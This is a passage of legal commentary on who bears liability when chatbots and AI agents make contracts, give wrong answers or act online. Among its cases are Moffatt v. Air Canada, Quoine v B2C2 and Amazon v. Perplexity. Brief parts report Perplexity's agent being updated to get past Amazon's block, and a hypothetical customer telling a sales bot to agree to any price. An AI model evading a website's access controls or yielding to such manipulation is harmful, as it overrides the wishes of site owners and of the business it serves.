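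When a business sells through a ticket machine, the only terms are those it posted before the sale, because the machine cannot negotiate. A business that uses a chatbot will find it much harder to insist that only its posted terms count, because the chatbot can discuss a price and appear to agree to a lower one.

The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit reached a similar result for computers in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972). A Kansas driver had let his car insurance lapse and then had an accident. He paid the premium afterward, and the insurer's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. The insurer asked the court to declare that it owed nothing. The court held it to the policy, reasoning that the computer had only followed the instructions and information the company's staff had given it. In 2007 an English judge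 likewise held that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued without their knowledge, because the insurers had set the criteria in advance.

In all three cases the machine carried out a decision that people had already made. That reasoning fits a language model less well, because its output may contain a price or a promise that nobody at the business decided on.

### Contracts that no human reads

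Every US state except New York has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (Massachusetts Legislature, *Automated transactions; contracts*). A person can also form a contract with a program by doing something they are free to refuse, such as clicking a button, if they have reason to know it will complete the deal.

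The Act calls such a program an electronic agent, meaning one that acts for a person without that person's review. Despite the name, the drafters regarded it as a tool, not an agent in the legal sense. They reasoned that the intention needed for a contract comes from the way people program and use the machine. Section 9 therefore attributes an electronic record to a person if it was the act of that person or of that person's programs. For example, if a factory's computer orders more steel when stocks run low, the order counts as the factory's.

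This rules out the argument that there is no contract because no human agreed to it. Under the Act, ordinary contract law still determines whether a particular sentence from a chatbot is an offer and what the sentence means.

Section 10 deals mainly with customers' mistakes. Suppose a woman ordering from a shop's program types 1,000 instead of 100, and the program gives her no chance to correct it. She can cancel if she tells the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions to return or destroy the goods, and has not benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right by contract, but it can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen. If the shop's program makes the error, the shop must generally rely on the ordinary law of mistake. This divides the risk fairly, since the shop chose the program. The drafters also foresaw that programs might learn from experience and act autonomously,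 and they left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

Article 12 of the 2005 UN convention on electronic communications similarly provides that an international contract between businesses is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each step an automated system took.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts laws that countries may choose to enact, went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The law expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input, as language models can. Unless the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, the law attributes each action to the person who used the system to carry it out. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system,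 who controlled its settings and who benefited. If a dealer rents a sales bot, the user would normally be the dealer rather than the company that trained the model. The dealer cannot avoid attribution just because the output was unexpected, though it may have a claim against its supplier.

Under Article 8, the customer may not rely on an automated action if the dealer could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the dealer did not expect it. The parties can agree otherwise. The article is optional because some people involved in drafting it thought that existing law was enough and that a special rule might interfere with it.

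Businesses can also settle these questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard terms for companies that contract through automated systems. It is a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case about a chatbot's promise was not decided under contract law. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-fare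 tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, concluded that the argument amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", though people often retell this as the airline's own claim. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it appeared on a fixed page or came from a chatbot. The argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had been chatting with an employee, since businesses usually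 answer for what their staff tell customers.

Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement that the defendant made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers thought Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

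Moffatt might also have argued breach of contract, on the basis that the airline promised a refund and Moffatt accepted by buying the tickets. That claim would not have required proof that the airline was careless. The tribunal did not consider this argument, and it rejected Air Canada's contractual defense because the airline described its terms without producing them.

The difference between negligence and contract claims matters more for newer chatbots. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal found a lack of care without any evidence about testing. That was reasonable if someone had written the answer in advance and could have compared it with the web page. But if a language model gives a wrong answer once in ten thousand conversations, a conflict with the web page proves that the answer was wrong without proving that the airline was careless.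 An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defeat a negligence claim but could still lose a contract claim.

The calculation of damages is also debatable. Rivers treated the bereavement fare, about C$380 each way before taxes and charges, as the market value of the flights. Moffatt therefore received almost exactly what he would have if the promise had been binding. A stricter court might have said that a seat bought the day before departure was worth its full price, and that Moffatt had lost nothing by paying it.

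The ruling does not bind other courts, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from older cases on pre-programmed tools. Both descriptions are fair. The part of the ruling most likely to last is the tribunal's refusal to treat information from a chatbot as less dependable than information on a web page.

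### A trade at 250 times the market price

Moffatt had no reason to think the chatbot was wrong. Contract law has a separate doctrine, unilateral mistake, for cases where one party makes an error and the other takes advantage of it. The leading decision on how it applies to automated contracts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. That program had supplied most of the offers on Quoine's exchange, so the offers gradually ran out. On the night of April 19, the exchange's software calculated that two traders could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought the currency ether for them at the best price available. The offers came from a trading firm called B2C2, whose program offered ether at about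 10 bitcoin each, when the market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12.

Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had programmed 10 as a fallback price so that the software could keep running when it had too few offers to calculate one. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

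Quoine replied that the trades were invalid because the two traders had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void at common law if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other actually knows it. Equity, the body of law that lets judges soften strict legal rules, is more flexible. It lets a court set aside a contract if the other party merely should have known of the mistake, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

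Four of the five judges rejected this defense. They reasoned that both programs had worked as designed, and that the traders were mistaken in assuming that the exchange would not break down, not about a term of the contract. Even if this mistake counted, the defense required B2C2 to have known of it, and nobody there was watching at midnight. The majority therefore examined the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to protect his firm against the unexpected and never thought such a trade was a real possibility. B2C2 therefore won its contract claim.

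Judge Jonathan Mance disagreed because he thought the majority's test required Boonen to foresee what would go wrong that night, which he could not have done. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known the circumstances of the trades. That was easy to answer, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using one does not mean accepting every absurd result.

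The majority objected that the parties had chosen a system in which nobody took a last look at trades. The parties could have agreed on a right to cancel. Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but all five judges held that the notice was not part of the contract. The majority's approach also gives traders certainty, which matters when a program may resell what it buys within seconds. Mance partly met this concern by proposing relief only in equity, where a court can refuse to undo a trade if that would harm an innocent third party. His view seems better on these facts, because B2C2 recognized the error at once and did not suggest that reversing the trades would harm it.

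### Whose knowledge counts for a learned model

The majority's test depends on B2C2's program being deterministic, which let the judges trace the price back to the man who had chosen it. A language model is not deterministic in this way, and when it quotes a price, there may be no such person. The developer's engineers trained the model without thinking about any particular shop, and the shop's manager knows what the goods cost but did not choose the sentence. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence, and the Court of Appeal repeatedly confined its reasoning to deterministic programs.

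Part of the test would still work. It covers people who run a program as well as those who write it, and it treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. Suppose a shop's manager reads the chat logs, sees that the bot keeps accepting orders in which customers have plainly typed an extra zero, and leaves it running for the income. The manager's knowledge should count, even if someone else trained the model. The same should apply if the manager has told the bot never to point out a customer's mistake.

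The doctrine of mistake is hard to apply in the ordinary case, where nobody at the business expected or noticed a mistake. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, whom the Court of Appeal quoted, warned that a business could escape the doctrine entirely by letting software make its contracts. The majority answered that the programmer need only have had the general type of mistake in mind, not its details. That answer is less useful for a general-purpose model, because anyone who deploys one can foresee that customers will make almost every type of mistake, yet may have no particular type in mind. A court would have to find that the business knew about nearly every mistake or about none. The argument over whether OpenAI's general awareness of errors amounted to actual malice raised a similar problem.

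Mance's test is easier to apply to a learned model because it does not depend on how the program arrived at the price. Its weakness is that few prices are as absurd as 250 times the market rate. If a program buys at 30% above the market, a reasonable trader might see a mistake, a shortage or just a poor bargain, and the party that lost money would be tempted to call it a mistake afterward.

UNCITRAL considered a general rule on state of mind for its Model Law. One suggestion was to infer a person's intentions from the system's design and the circumstances in which the person used it. The drafters decided to leave the matter to judges, because national laws and the possible situations vary too much.

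### A car for one dollar

Suppose an American car dealer's website has a sales bot that runs on a rented language model. A customer asks about a new car listed at $48,000. The bot replies that she can have it for one dollar, and she types that she accepts. The dealer refuses to hand over the car.

The bot's reply names a particular car, a price and a buyer, so it looks more like an offer than an advertisement does. Under UETA, it doesn't matter that nobody at the dealership saw the reply. The low price alone doesn't prevent a contract, since courts do not normally ask whether a price is fair. American law usually requires a signed record for a sale of goods at $500 or more, but this price is far below that limit.

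The customer's case is weak because courts interpret words as a reasonable person in her position would, and such a person would suspect a malfunction or a joke. Her case is even weaker if she had told the bot to agree with everything she said and to call each answer legally binding, because the supposed offer would then be little more than her own words.

A customer might argue that the dealer gave the bot authority to sell cars. With a human salesperson, the law distinguishes actual authority, which the employer has granted, from apparent authority, which the employer's own conduct leads customers reasonably to believe the salesperson has. A dealer that puts someone behind a sales desk cannot rely on a secret instruction never to discount by more than 5%, but no customer could reasonably believe that a salesperson may give cars away. The bot is a tool and not a legal agent, so these rules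 apply to it only by analogy, but they still help in judging what customers may expect from a bot whose job is to discuss prices.

If a court found a contract, the dealer would argue mistake. American courts can generally set aside a contract if one party was mistaken about something basic, the mistake makes a serious difference, the other party had reason to know of it, and the mistaken party had not taken on the risk of it. The customer could argue that the dealer took on that risk by using a language model for sales when everyone knows that such models make errors. That argument deserves some weight for small errors, but it is much less attractive from a customer who knew the price was wrong and hoped to profit from it.

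Singapore's courts would probably also side with the dealer. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), they refused to enforce online purchases at a mistaken price because the buyers knew about the mistake. The customer could cite *Quoine* and argue that the dealer's only mistake was assuming its bot would work properly. The dealer would answer that B2C2 had chosen its price of 10 bitcoin in advance, whereas nobody at the dealership had chosen one dollar. The programmer's knowledge would not matter here, because the customer was a person who read the price herself.

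Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law should produce the same result, but the dealer must show that it could not reasonably have expected the offer. If the supplier had warned the dealer that users could get the bot to agree to any price, and the dealer put it online anyway, a court might decide that the dealer should have expected such an offer. The dealer could still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which Article 8 leaves in place.

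The customer would not do better with a claim like Moffatt's. Misrepresentation usually concerns existing facts, such as an airline's refund policy, rather than a promise to sell. She would also have to show that she reasonably relied on the bot. If she sold her old car because she expected a new one for a dollar, a court would probably say that she should have called the dealer first.

The result changes if the bot offers the car for $44,000. Dealers often give discounts of that size, so the customer has no reason to suspect an error. The dealer should have to honor the price even if its manager would never have approved it, just as it would if a salesperson had ignored a secret limit. An offer of $25,000 is harder to judge because it might be a mistake or a clearance sale. The court would need to know how the dealer had advertised the car, what the customer had asked and whether she had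 questioned the price. A clear notice beside the chat window that a manager must confirm every price would help the dealer, because the customer could not reasonably treat the bot's answer as final.

Now suppose the customer had told her own AI agent to find the cheapest new car and buy it, and the agent accepted the one-dollar offer while she slept. UETA allows the two programs to form a contract, but no human on either side knew the price. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, a court would ask whether the customer, or whoever programmed her agent, had meant to exploit mistakes. An instruction to find the cheapest car does not show that, so she might keep her bargain. Mance would ask what she would have thought if she had seen the offer, and would let the dealer cancel. Article 8 is less clear because its test is what she could reasonably be expected to have known, and a court would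 have to decide whether to assume she was awake and reading the messages.

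## Moving the loss by terms of service, indemnity and insurance

A court that makes a car dealer honor its bot's price decides only what the dealer owes the customer. The dealer may be able to recover its loss from the company that supplied the bot, or from an insurer, depending on its contracts with them. Such contracts often determine who finally pays after a court has assigned liability.

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. OpenAI's terms applied to Frederick Riehl, the editor who used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit, but they did not prevent Mark Walters from suing over what ChatGPT told Riehl about him.

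### What users and deployers accept

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which have separate terms. Users agree to the clause "You are responsible for Content", where "Content" includes both their prompts and ChatGPT's output. OpenAI also transfers any rights it has in the output to the user. If the output has no human author, there may be no copyright to transfer, but the user is still responsible for it under the terms.

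Users also accept that they rely on outputs at their "sole risk". If a user has a claim, OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or the fees for the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, and excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240.

Other developers' consumer terms are similar. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) compared the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as they stood in November 2025. None of the six companies promised accurate answers, even to paying customers, and the terms made users solely responsible for outputs. The paper objects that users have no control over how the model works. The complaint is fair from someone who asked a neutral question and got a false answer. The developers can reply that they don't know whether an answer will end up in a school essay or a loan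 application, and that they could not offer cheap subscriptions if they insured every use.

A business that pays to build on another company's model accepts comparable terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make it the "Customer's responsibility to evaluate whether Outputs are appropriate" and require the customer to tell its own users to check factual statements before relying on them. An airline would find this requirement hard to reconcile with *Moffatt*, where the tribunal thought that passengers should not have to check a chatbot against the rest of the website. Anthropic limits its liability to 12 months' fees, and the limit expressly covers negligence and strict product liability.

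### Arbitration and Battle v. Microsoft

OpenAI's consumer terms send most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge or jury, and they bar users from joining class actions. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and they can still use a small claims court, which would be enough for a loss the size of Moffatt's.

An arbitration clause can even cover a defamation claim, if the person defamed is a customer. Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million in 2023. Haynes Boone explains that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, and stated that he had been sentenced to 18 years in prison. His complaint also covered Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot.

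In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), a federal court in Maryland sent the whole dispute to arbitration. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003, years before Bing or Copilot existed. Microsoft updated its terms every 12 to 18 months, and account holders had to click "Next" to continue. The terms required arbitration of any claim "concerning the Services", under any legal theory, except for certain intellectual property disputes. The Services included Bing and Copilot.

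Battle had no lawyer and barely answered Microsoft's arguments, so the decision is weak authority for harder cases. The judge reasoned that his claims arose from his use of Microsoft's services. But a false statement damages a reputation when other people read it, and Battle would have had the same complaint if he had never opened an account. A lawyer could have argued that nobody opening an account expects to give up the right to sue over what the company later tells strangers about them. However, the ordinary meaning of the clause was broad enough to cover his claim.

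The court paused the lawsuit rather than dismissing it, and Haynes Boone found nothing on the docket to show whether the arbitration had finished. An arbitrator could award Battle the same damages as a court, but the result would set no precedent and might never become public. Claims Journal reports that Robby Starbuck's claim against Google is proceeding in open court and has already produced a 36-page decision.

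### Copyright indemnities and their conditions

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. Several developers offer business customers a copyright indemnity, partly because customers might otherwise be afraid to publish the model's output. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, if the customer uses an enterprise version of ChatGPT or builds on OpenAI's models through its programming interface. Anthropic promises to defend customers against such claims and pay the resulting judgments and approved settlements. Anthropic's 12-month cap does not apply to this promise.

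Anthropic's indemnity covers only paid use, and JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that users of free versions generally get no such protection. A business that uses OpenAI's consumer service must itself indemnify OpenAI, under the consumer terms, against claims arising from that use.

OpenAI's indemnity does not apply if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, which would rule out a company that asked for a picture of Chewbacca. It also does not apply if the customer ignored OpenAI's filters or had no right to use the material in the prompt. The indemnity excludes trademark claims over the commercial use of an output, and features still in testing.

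In the United States, a copyright lawyer might advise a business that wants to own an AI-generated picture to have a person edit it creatively. But under another exclusion, OpenAI's indemnity does not apply where the customer has modified the output or combined it with another company's product. Read literally, this excludes even a picture that already infringed before anyone edited it. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower, because it applies to a claim only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification.

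These promises concern intellectual property, so they would not have helped Air Canada with Moffatt's claim, and they do not cover a customer whose chatbot defames or injures someone.

### Terms for AI agents

OpenAI has added terms for agents, which can buy things and send messages. It tells users "You are responsible for actions they take" and makes them responsible for whatever agents share on their behalf. Users must set clear instructions and limits, review what agents do, and provide oversight suited to the possible consequences. They are also responsible for agents' purchases and must report errors promptly to the bank or payment provider.

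This is reasonable when the user has given an agent a company credit card and vague instructions, since only the user knew what access the agent had. It is harder to defend when the agent ignores a clear spending limit. The clause has no exception for that case, so the user would have to rely on consumer law or on a claim limited by OpenAI's liability cap. The clause also calls for review that many people use an agent to avoid.

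Someone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT for others is likewise "solely responsible" to OpenAI for output based on the builder's instructions and content. These clauses settle only how OpenAI and its customer divide the loss after an agent sends a shop a mistaken order or deletes a stranger's files. They do not bind the shop or the stranger.

### Insurers exclude AI, and others sell it back

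A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Until recently, most such policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" coverage to the way ordinary policies covered hacking losses twenty years ago, before insurers excluded them and sold separate cyber policies. Insurers have little history to use in pricing AI losses, and one fault can produce thousands of identical claims at once.

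The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Jergler (2026) lists three in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for that last category. CG 35 08 applies to the cover for a business's products and completed work, and excludes bodily injury and property damage from it.

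Insurers moved quickly to exclude generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state-level filings of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them in force by July 31. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance. Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among the insurers that had filed by April, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). That headline goes further than the figures, because a filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show how many policies contain it. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expected the extent of the exclusions' use to become clear only as policies come up for renewal.

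The exclusions apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI, and insurers and customers will probably dispute the meaning of those words. A builder who used AI for only one estimate could lose cover if that estimate contributed to an accident. The builder could answer that American courts usually read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts against the insurer. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) points out that a policy that does not mention AI can also lead to a dispute over cover.

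When insurers excluded cyber losses, businesses could already buy separate cyber policies, but in August 2026 Trades Coverage found no equivalent AI policy from a state-licensed insurer. New products are appearing. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for businesses that use AI agents, available from January 1, 2027. The policy applies when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate or unsafe output, among other events. It can pay for the business's own losses, such as money an agent sent to a fraudster or charges an agent ran up in an endless loop. It can also cover claims by others for discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, injury and property damage. Cowbell's announcement does not list defamation, so a business worried that its AI might falsely accuse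 someone would need to check the policy itself.

Other insurers are adding AI to existing policies. McGee's *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (2026) reports that CFC has added AI to its intellectual property cover, following a similar move by Beazley. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. All of this cover is voluntary, though some proposals for AI agents would make insurance compulsory.

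### What a contract cannot move

Consumer law limits what a company can achieve with its terms. In the EU, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense, contrary to good faith. Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms they studied may fail this test because they give users responsibilities that users have no practical way to meet. In the United States, companies have more freedom, but California law, which governs both OpenAI's and Anthropic's American terms, does not let a contract excuse fraud or willful injury.

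Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, manufacturers cannot contract out of liability to an injured person, but two businesses can still agree which of them will ultimately bear the cost. Reed Smith advises companies to review their indemnities and insurance.

An indemnity also protects a customer only if the company that gave it can pay. If a developer becomes insolvent, its customer still owes the victim and has an unpaid claim against the developer. The risk is greater when thousands of customers rent the same model, because a single flaw could lead all of them to claim at once. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that it has given uncapped indemnities and that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Its insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright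 settlement.

### Following a loss of $100,000

Suppose an American shop sells wood stoves, and its chatbot runs on a model that the shop rents on terms like Anthropic's. A customer asks the chatbot how far a stove must stand from a wooden wall, and its answer is two inches. The stove starts a fire that does $100,000 of damage to a neighbor's house. The neighbor has no insurance. She has never used the chatbot, so no terms limit her claim. A court finds that the shop was careless not to test the chatbot on safety questions, and orders the shop to pay her the full amount.

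The shop tries to recover the $100,000 from the developer, but the indemnity does not apply because this is not an intellectual property claim. If the shop shows that the developer was at fault, the cap limits its recovery to the previous year's fees, which were $6,000. The developer may also argue that it owes nothing because the shop's payment to the neighbor is an indirect loss. The shop therefore bears at least $94,000 of the loss. If the $100,000 had been a copyright award over a product description that the model wrote, the developer might have had to pay all of it.

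Next the shop calls its insurer. An ordinary general liability policy would probably pay, less any deductible. If the policy includes CG 40 47, the insurer can refuse because the damage arose out of generative AI. CG 40 48 would not affect this claim, since it leaves property damage covered. A policy like Cowbell's could also pay, up to its limit. An insurer that pays usually takes over the shop's claim against the developer, but the same $6,000 cap would apply.

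If the shop has no insurance cover and cannot pay, the neighbor can sue the developer directly. The cap does not bind her, but she has to prove that the developer was careless or that its model was a defective product. If she wins, the developer may try to pass the loss back to the shop. Anthropic's terms require a customer to cover claims related to inputs, including those of the customer's own users, and the developer could say that the fire began with a question typed into the chatbot. The shop would reply that the neighbor is suing over the chatbot's output. Even if the developer won that argument, the shop would have no money to pay it.

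## Who acted when an AI agent acts

ChatGPT's false story that Mark Walters had embezzled money did no damage, because Frederick Riehl doubted it and checked it before publishing anything. An AI agent can act without such a check. If it emails the story to 500 subscribers, pays the wrong supplier or deletes a customer database, the harm is done before anyone reviews the action.

The technical difference between a chatbot and an agent is fairly small. An agent is still a language model that generates text, but ordinary software carries out some of that text as commands, such as an instruction to click a button. The software sends the result back to the model, which generates the next command, and so on until the task is finished or someone stops it. One request from a user can lead to dozens of actions that the user never sees.

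The legal difference is larger, because a warning to check the output is little use if the agent acts on it at once, and a company can no longer argue that the injured person chose to follow bad advice. Many statutes also impose liability on whoever does a particular thing, such as entering a computer system or rejecting a job applicant, so a court has to decide who did it. The first American appeals court to face that question with an AI agent did so in a case about online shopping.

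### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI search company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to find a phone charger on Amazon and buy it through her account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant.

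PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of what happened next. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued in November.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. A violation can be a crime, and a victim whose losses reach $5,000 can also sue.

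On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, even if its customers had, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports, and vacated it on August 4.

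### Which computer contacted Amazon

The Ninth Circuit's decision depended on how the Comet browser works, which WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's computer, where it requests and displays a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction about what to do on the page. The Assistant follows the instruction in the browser, and only the browser communicates with Amazon.

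Amazon did not really dispute this. Its expert conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity", according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. The judges took their clearest description of the system from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

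The court then considered who had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so, which means a person, and the court held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It concluded that the user had gained entry to Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not done so merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

Calling the Assistant a tool means that the software itself was not the one acting, but it leaves open whether the user or Perplexity was using it. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers played an active part because they directed the Assistant's steps. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to a report carried by Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter.

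The court's emphasis on direct contact between servers is not entirely convincing. Someone who flies a drone through a neighbor's window has invaded the house, even if they never set foot in it. The user's role better supports the result, because she owned the account, was entitled to shop there, and chose the task. If she asks for a phone charger and the Assistant buys one, it makes sense to say that she did the shopping.

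The California claim deserved more attention. The court accepted that the state statute defines access more broadly, but said that the focus is still on the person "accessing or causing the access". California's definition includes causing input to a computer. A company whose servers send the Assistant instructions on which button to click arguably causes such input, regardless of who owns the browser.

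### Lenity and the user's own risk

The judges supported their reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule applied even though Amazon's suit was civil, because the CFAA must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. The court also worried that Amazon's theory "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping Perplexity gain access.

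This is a sensible worry, but the court's answer seems to put users at risk in a different way. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, and Amazon has forbidden AI agents, she might be the one without authorization. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) should protect most users from that conclusion. In that case, a police officer had looked up a license plate for money in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because the statute covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not misusing parts that are open to the user. A customer who is allowed into her own account is in a similar position, although *Van Buren* concerned a forbidden purpose and not a forbidden tool.

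She could still be breaking her contract with Amazon. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman says that if websites can enforce any restriction they like, people risk liability for everyday browsing. But he also says that Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and that it is not obvious why the law should ignore them.

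### What the court refused to decide

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass. It did not need to decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court also reserved judgment on developers with more control over their agents. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

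In August Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are entitled to protect themselves against the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of AI agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court rejected the request on September 10. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

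Amazon then changed its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit about its servers. If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the judges believed, the ruling loses much of its factual basis. Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and showing customers a message that unauthorized agents violate its Conditions of Use. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

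Contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail. The data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was probably not unauthorized access. But according to Ropes & Gray, the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

### Two earlier cases about other people's software

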